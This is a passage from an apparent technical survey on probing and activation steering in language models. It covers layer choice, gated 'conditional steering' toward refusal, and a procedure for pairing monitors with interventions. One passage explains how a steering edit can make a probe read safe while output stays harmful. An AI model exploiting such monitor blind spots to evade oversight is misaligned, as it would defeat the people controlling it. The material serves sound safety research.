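In MDLM, sentiment probes were most accurate at layer 8, but steering worked best at layers 5 to 7. Steering from one extreme to the other changed the share of positive texts by 74.2 percentage points at layers 5 to 7 and 59.8 points at layers 9 to 11. In SEDD, the later layers were better for both probing and steering. Steering changed the share by 90.8 points at layers 8 to 10 and 38.8 points at layers 5 to 7.

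Zhou and colleagues conclude that the training objective determines whether monitoring and intervention favour different layers. Their comparison shows that the design alone doesn't determine the best steering layer, but it includes only one small model per objective. LLaDA, a larger model with the same type of objective as MDLM, doesn't fit a simple rule, because its layer 26 of 32 dominated steering while MDLM steered best in the middle. MDLM's probing accuracy is also nearly flat around its peak, at 84.7% on layer 8 and 84.0% on layer 7.

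### A late reading can still change the next token

In a model that writes one token at a time, a monitor at layer 24 can't trigger an edit at layer 14 in the same forward pass, because layer 14 has already run, but it can trigger one in the next pass. If the monitor detects a harmful reply as the model produces "Sure", the edit can start with the second token, and the model may still refuse.

Missing the boundary for one token is therefore usually recoverable, unless that token is itself the harmful act, such as a single "yes" that automatically approves a payment. A command to delete files is less urgent because it takes several tokens to write and does nothing until other software runs it, and that software can wait for the monitor's result. For a single critical token, the system can also hold it back and repeat the forward pass with the edit in place, though this requires extra computation.

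An edit at the next token doesn't change what the model has already computed. Models normally store the information attention needs from earlier tokens and keep using it in later passes. To change the source position in the prompt, the system has to process the prompt again from that token.

A late edit may also have to stop the model from copying an answer it has already written. The reasoning models that Scalena and colleagues studied often settled on an answer well before they finished writing, so a monitor for such a model should run throughout the reasoning and not only at the final answer.

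Timing also matters when steering diffusion models. In MDLM, topic-related features completed half of their growth in the first 2% of the refinement steps, while sentiment features took 23% to reach that point. Zhou and colleagues therefore steered each property most strongly while it was forming. Averaged over sentiment, topic and style, this gave almost the same control as constant steering in MDLM (89.1% compared with 89.5%), and the text was much more natural as measured by perplexity (59.7 compared with 86.3, where lower is better).

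### Conditional steering

Conditional steering combines monitoring and intervention by steering the model only when it detects a given condition. In *Programming Refusal with Conditional Activation Steering* (2024), the user writes rules of the form "if C1 then B1", where C1 is a condition and B1 is a behaviour. One example configuration checks the condition at layer 9 and adds the behaviour's direction at layers 10 to 15. This order, the opposite of "monitor deep, intervene early", lets both happen in the same forward pass.

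Later methods can decide at every token. *GAPS* (2026) describes them in terms of a gate $g$ between 0 and 1 that controls the strength of the push:

$$h_t \leftarrow h_t + \alpha\, g(h_t)\, v$$

Here $h_t$ is the state at token $t$, $v$ is the steering direction, and $\alpha$ is the maximum strength. In DSAS (2025), the gate is the output of a probe, so stronger signs of unwanted behaviour produce stronger steering.

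*Right Token, Right Time* (2026) compares several gates that all control a push at layer 16. Some read the state at layer 16 just before the push and can therefore act on the current token. Others use the entropy of the next-word prediction, which exists only after the last layer, so they act one token late. *Conditional Optimal Bridge for Riemannian Activation Steering* (2026) computes a gate once, at the last token of the prompt, and reuses it for the whole reply. This suits a request that is harmful from the start, but the gate can't respond if the reply becomes harmful halfway through.

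A monitor that reads a layer above the edit measures the edit's effect as well as the model's own state. The edit may therefore make the probe's score look safe even if the text is still harmful. Reading just before the edit avoids this within a forward pass, although attention can still bring in the effects of edits at earlier tokens.

Sadeghi and Becker tested a gate on factual questions, with the probe and the steering at the same layer, 44% of the way through each model. They steered the model towards "I don't know" either on every question or, with the gate, only on those where the probe predicted the model would not answer correctly. The table shows how many percentage points more often the model declined to answer. Uncertain errors are wrong answers that the model rarely repeated when asked again.

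| Model | Uncertain errors, always steered | With the gate | Correct answers, always steered | With the gate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.1-8B | 44 | 29 | 7 | 2 |
| Qwen3.5-9B | 30 | 25 | 3 | 0.8 |
| Gemma-3-12B | 18 | 17 | 0.8 | 0.6 |

The researchers required the gate to keep at least 80% of the benefit while cutting the loss of correct answers by at least half. The probe's gate met both conditions only in Qwen, and a gate based on the entropy of the first answer token met them only in Llama. But the probe's gate did better than steering every question more weakly. For the same loss of correct answers, the gate gained 29, 25 and 17 points on uncertain errors in Llama, Qwen and Gemma, compared with 25, 12 and 15 for weaker steering.

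Detecting an error doesn't guarantee that steering can prevent it. Steering every question increased refusals by only 2 to 5 points for confident errors, which the model repeated in at least four of five further attempts. No gate can fix this, because a gate only decides when to steer.

### How to choose both layers

The following procedure measures the two jobs separately before testing them together:

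1. Decide which output would do harm and whether a single token is enough to cause it. This determines whether the edit can wait for the next token.
2. Collect examples from the actual task. Use one part to compute the directions, another to choose the layers and a third for the final test.
3. Train a probe at every layer and at each plausible token position. Among the layers that perform about as well as the best one, prefer the earliest.
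4. Compute a steering direction separately at each layer, starting with the difference of averages. Steer one layer at a time at several relative strengths, with random directions for comparison, and measure the behaviour in complete replies.
5. Compare the steering layers at the same level of side effects on unrelated text.
6. If one layer does both jobs well, use it. Otherwise, prefer a monitor below the edit. If only a deeper monitor works, start the edit at the next token or repeat the pass.
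7. Test the combination on the third set of examples against constant steering, weaker constant steering and no steering. Repeat the procedure for each new model and type of task.

In step 3, the false alarm rate matters as much as the AUROC. Suppose 10 of 1,000 prompts are harmful, and a monitor catches nine of them but also flags 5% of the harmless ones. It flags about 50 harmless prompts, so only about 15% of its alarms are correct. If each alarm triggers steering, most of the steered replies will be to harmless prompts.

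Step 4 requires many runs, but a simpler model may narrow the search. *As Language Models Scale, Low-order Linear Depth Dynamics Emerge* (Nettasinghe and Joseph, 2026) approximated how a steering push travels through GPT-2 models with a 32-dimensional linear system. For GPT-2-large, the linear system ranked the layers by steering effect almost exactly as direct tests did, with correlations of 0.99 or higher. For the smallest GPT-2, the average correlation was about 0.77. The best depth again varied by task. The tests measured a concept score in the final internal state, not the generated text, so they can suggest layers to try but can't replace a test of behaviour.

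If several layers work, the same approach shows how to divide the push between them. Let $g_l$ be the effect of a push of size 1 at layer $l$. The sizes $u_l$ that produce a total effect $T$ with the smallest sum of squares are

$$u_l = \frac{T\, g_l}{\sum_k g_k^2}$$

so layers with a larger effect get a larger push. If three layers have effects of 1, 3 and 2 and the target is 7, the best sizes are 0.5, 1.5 and 1, whose squares add up to 3.5. Three equal pushes would need a total of 4.1, a single push at the second layer 5.4 and a single push at the last layer 12.3. In GPT-2-large, Nettasinghe and Joseph found that steering only the last layer often took about ten times as much as the best division.

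The Llama results of Sadeghi and Becker show how steps 3 to 6 might work out. For truthfulness, layer 12 has an AUROC only 0.002 below the best, and its steering effect is 94% of the strongest. For sentiment, layer 16 has an AUROC 0.003 below the best, and its steering effect is 98% of the strongest. One layer can therefore be used for both monitoring and intervention on each task, but the layer differs between tasks. These choices are provisional because steering had different side effects at different layers, which step 5 would correct.
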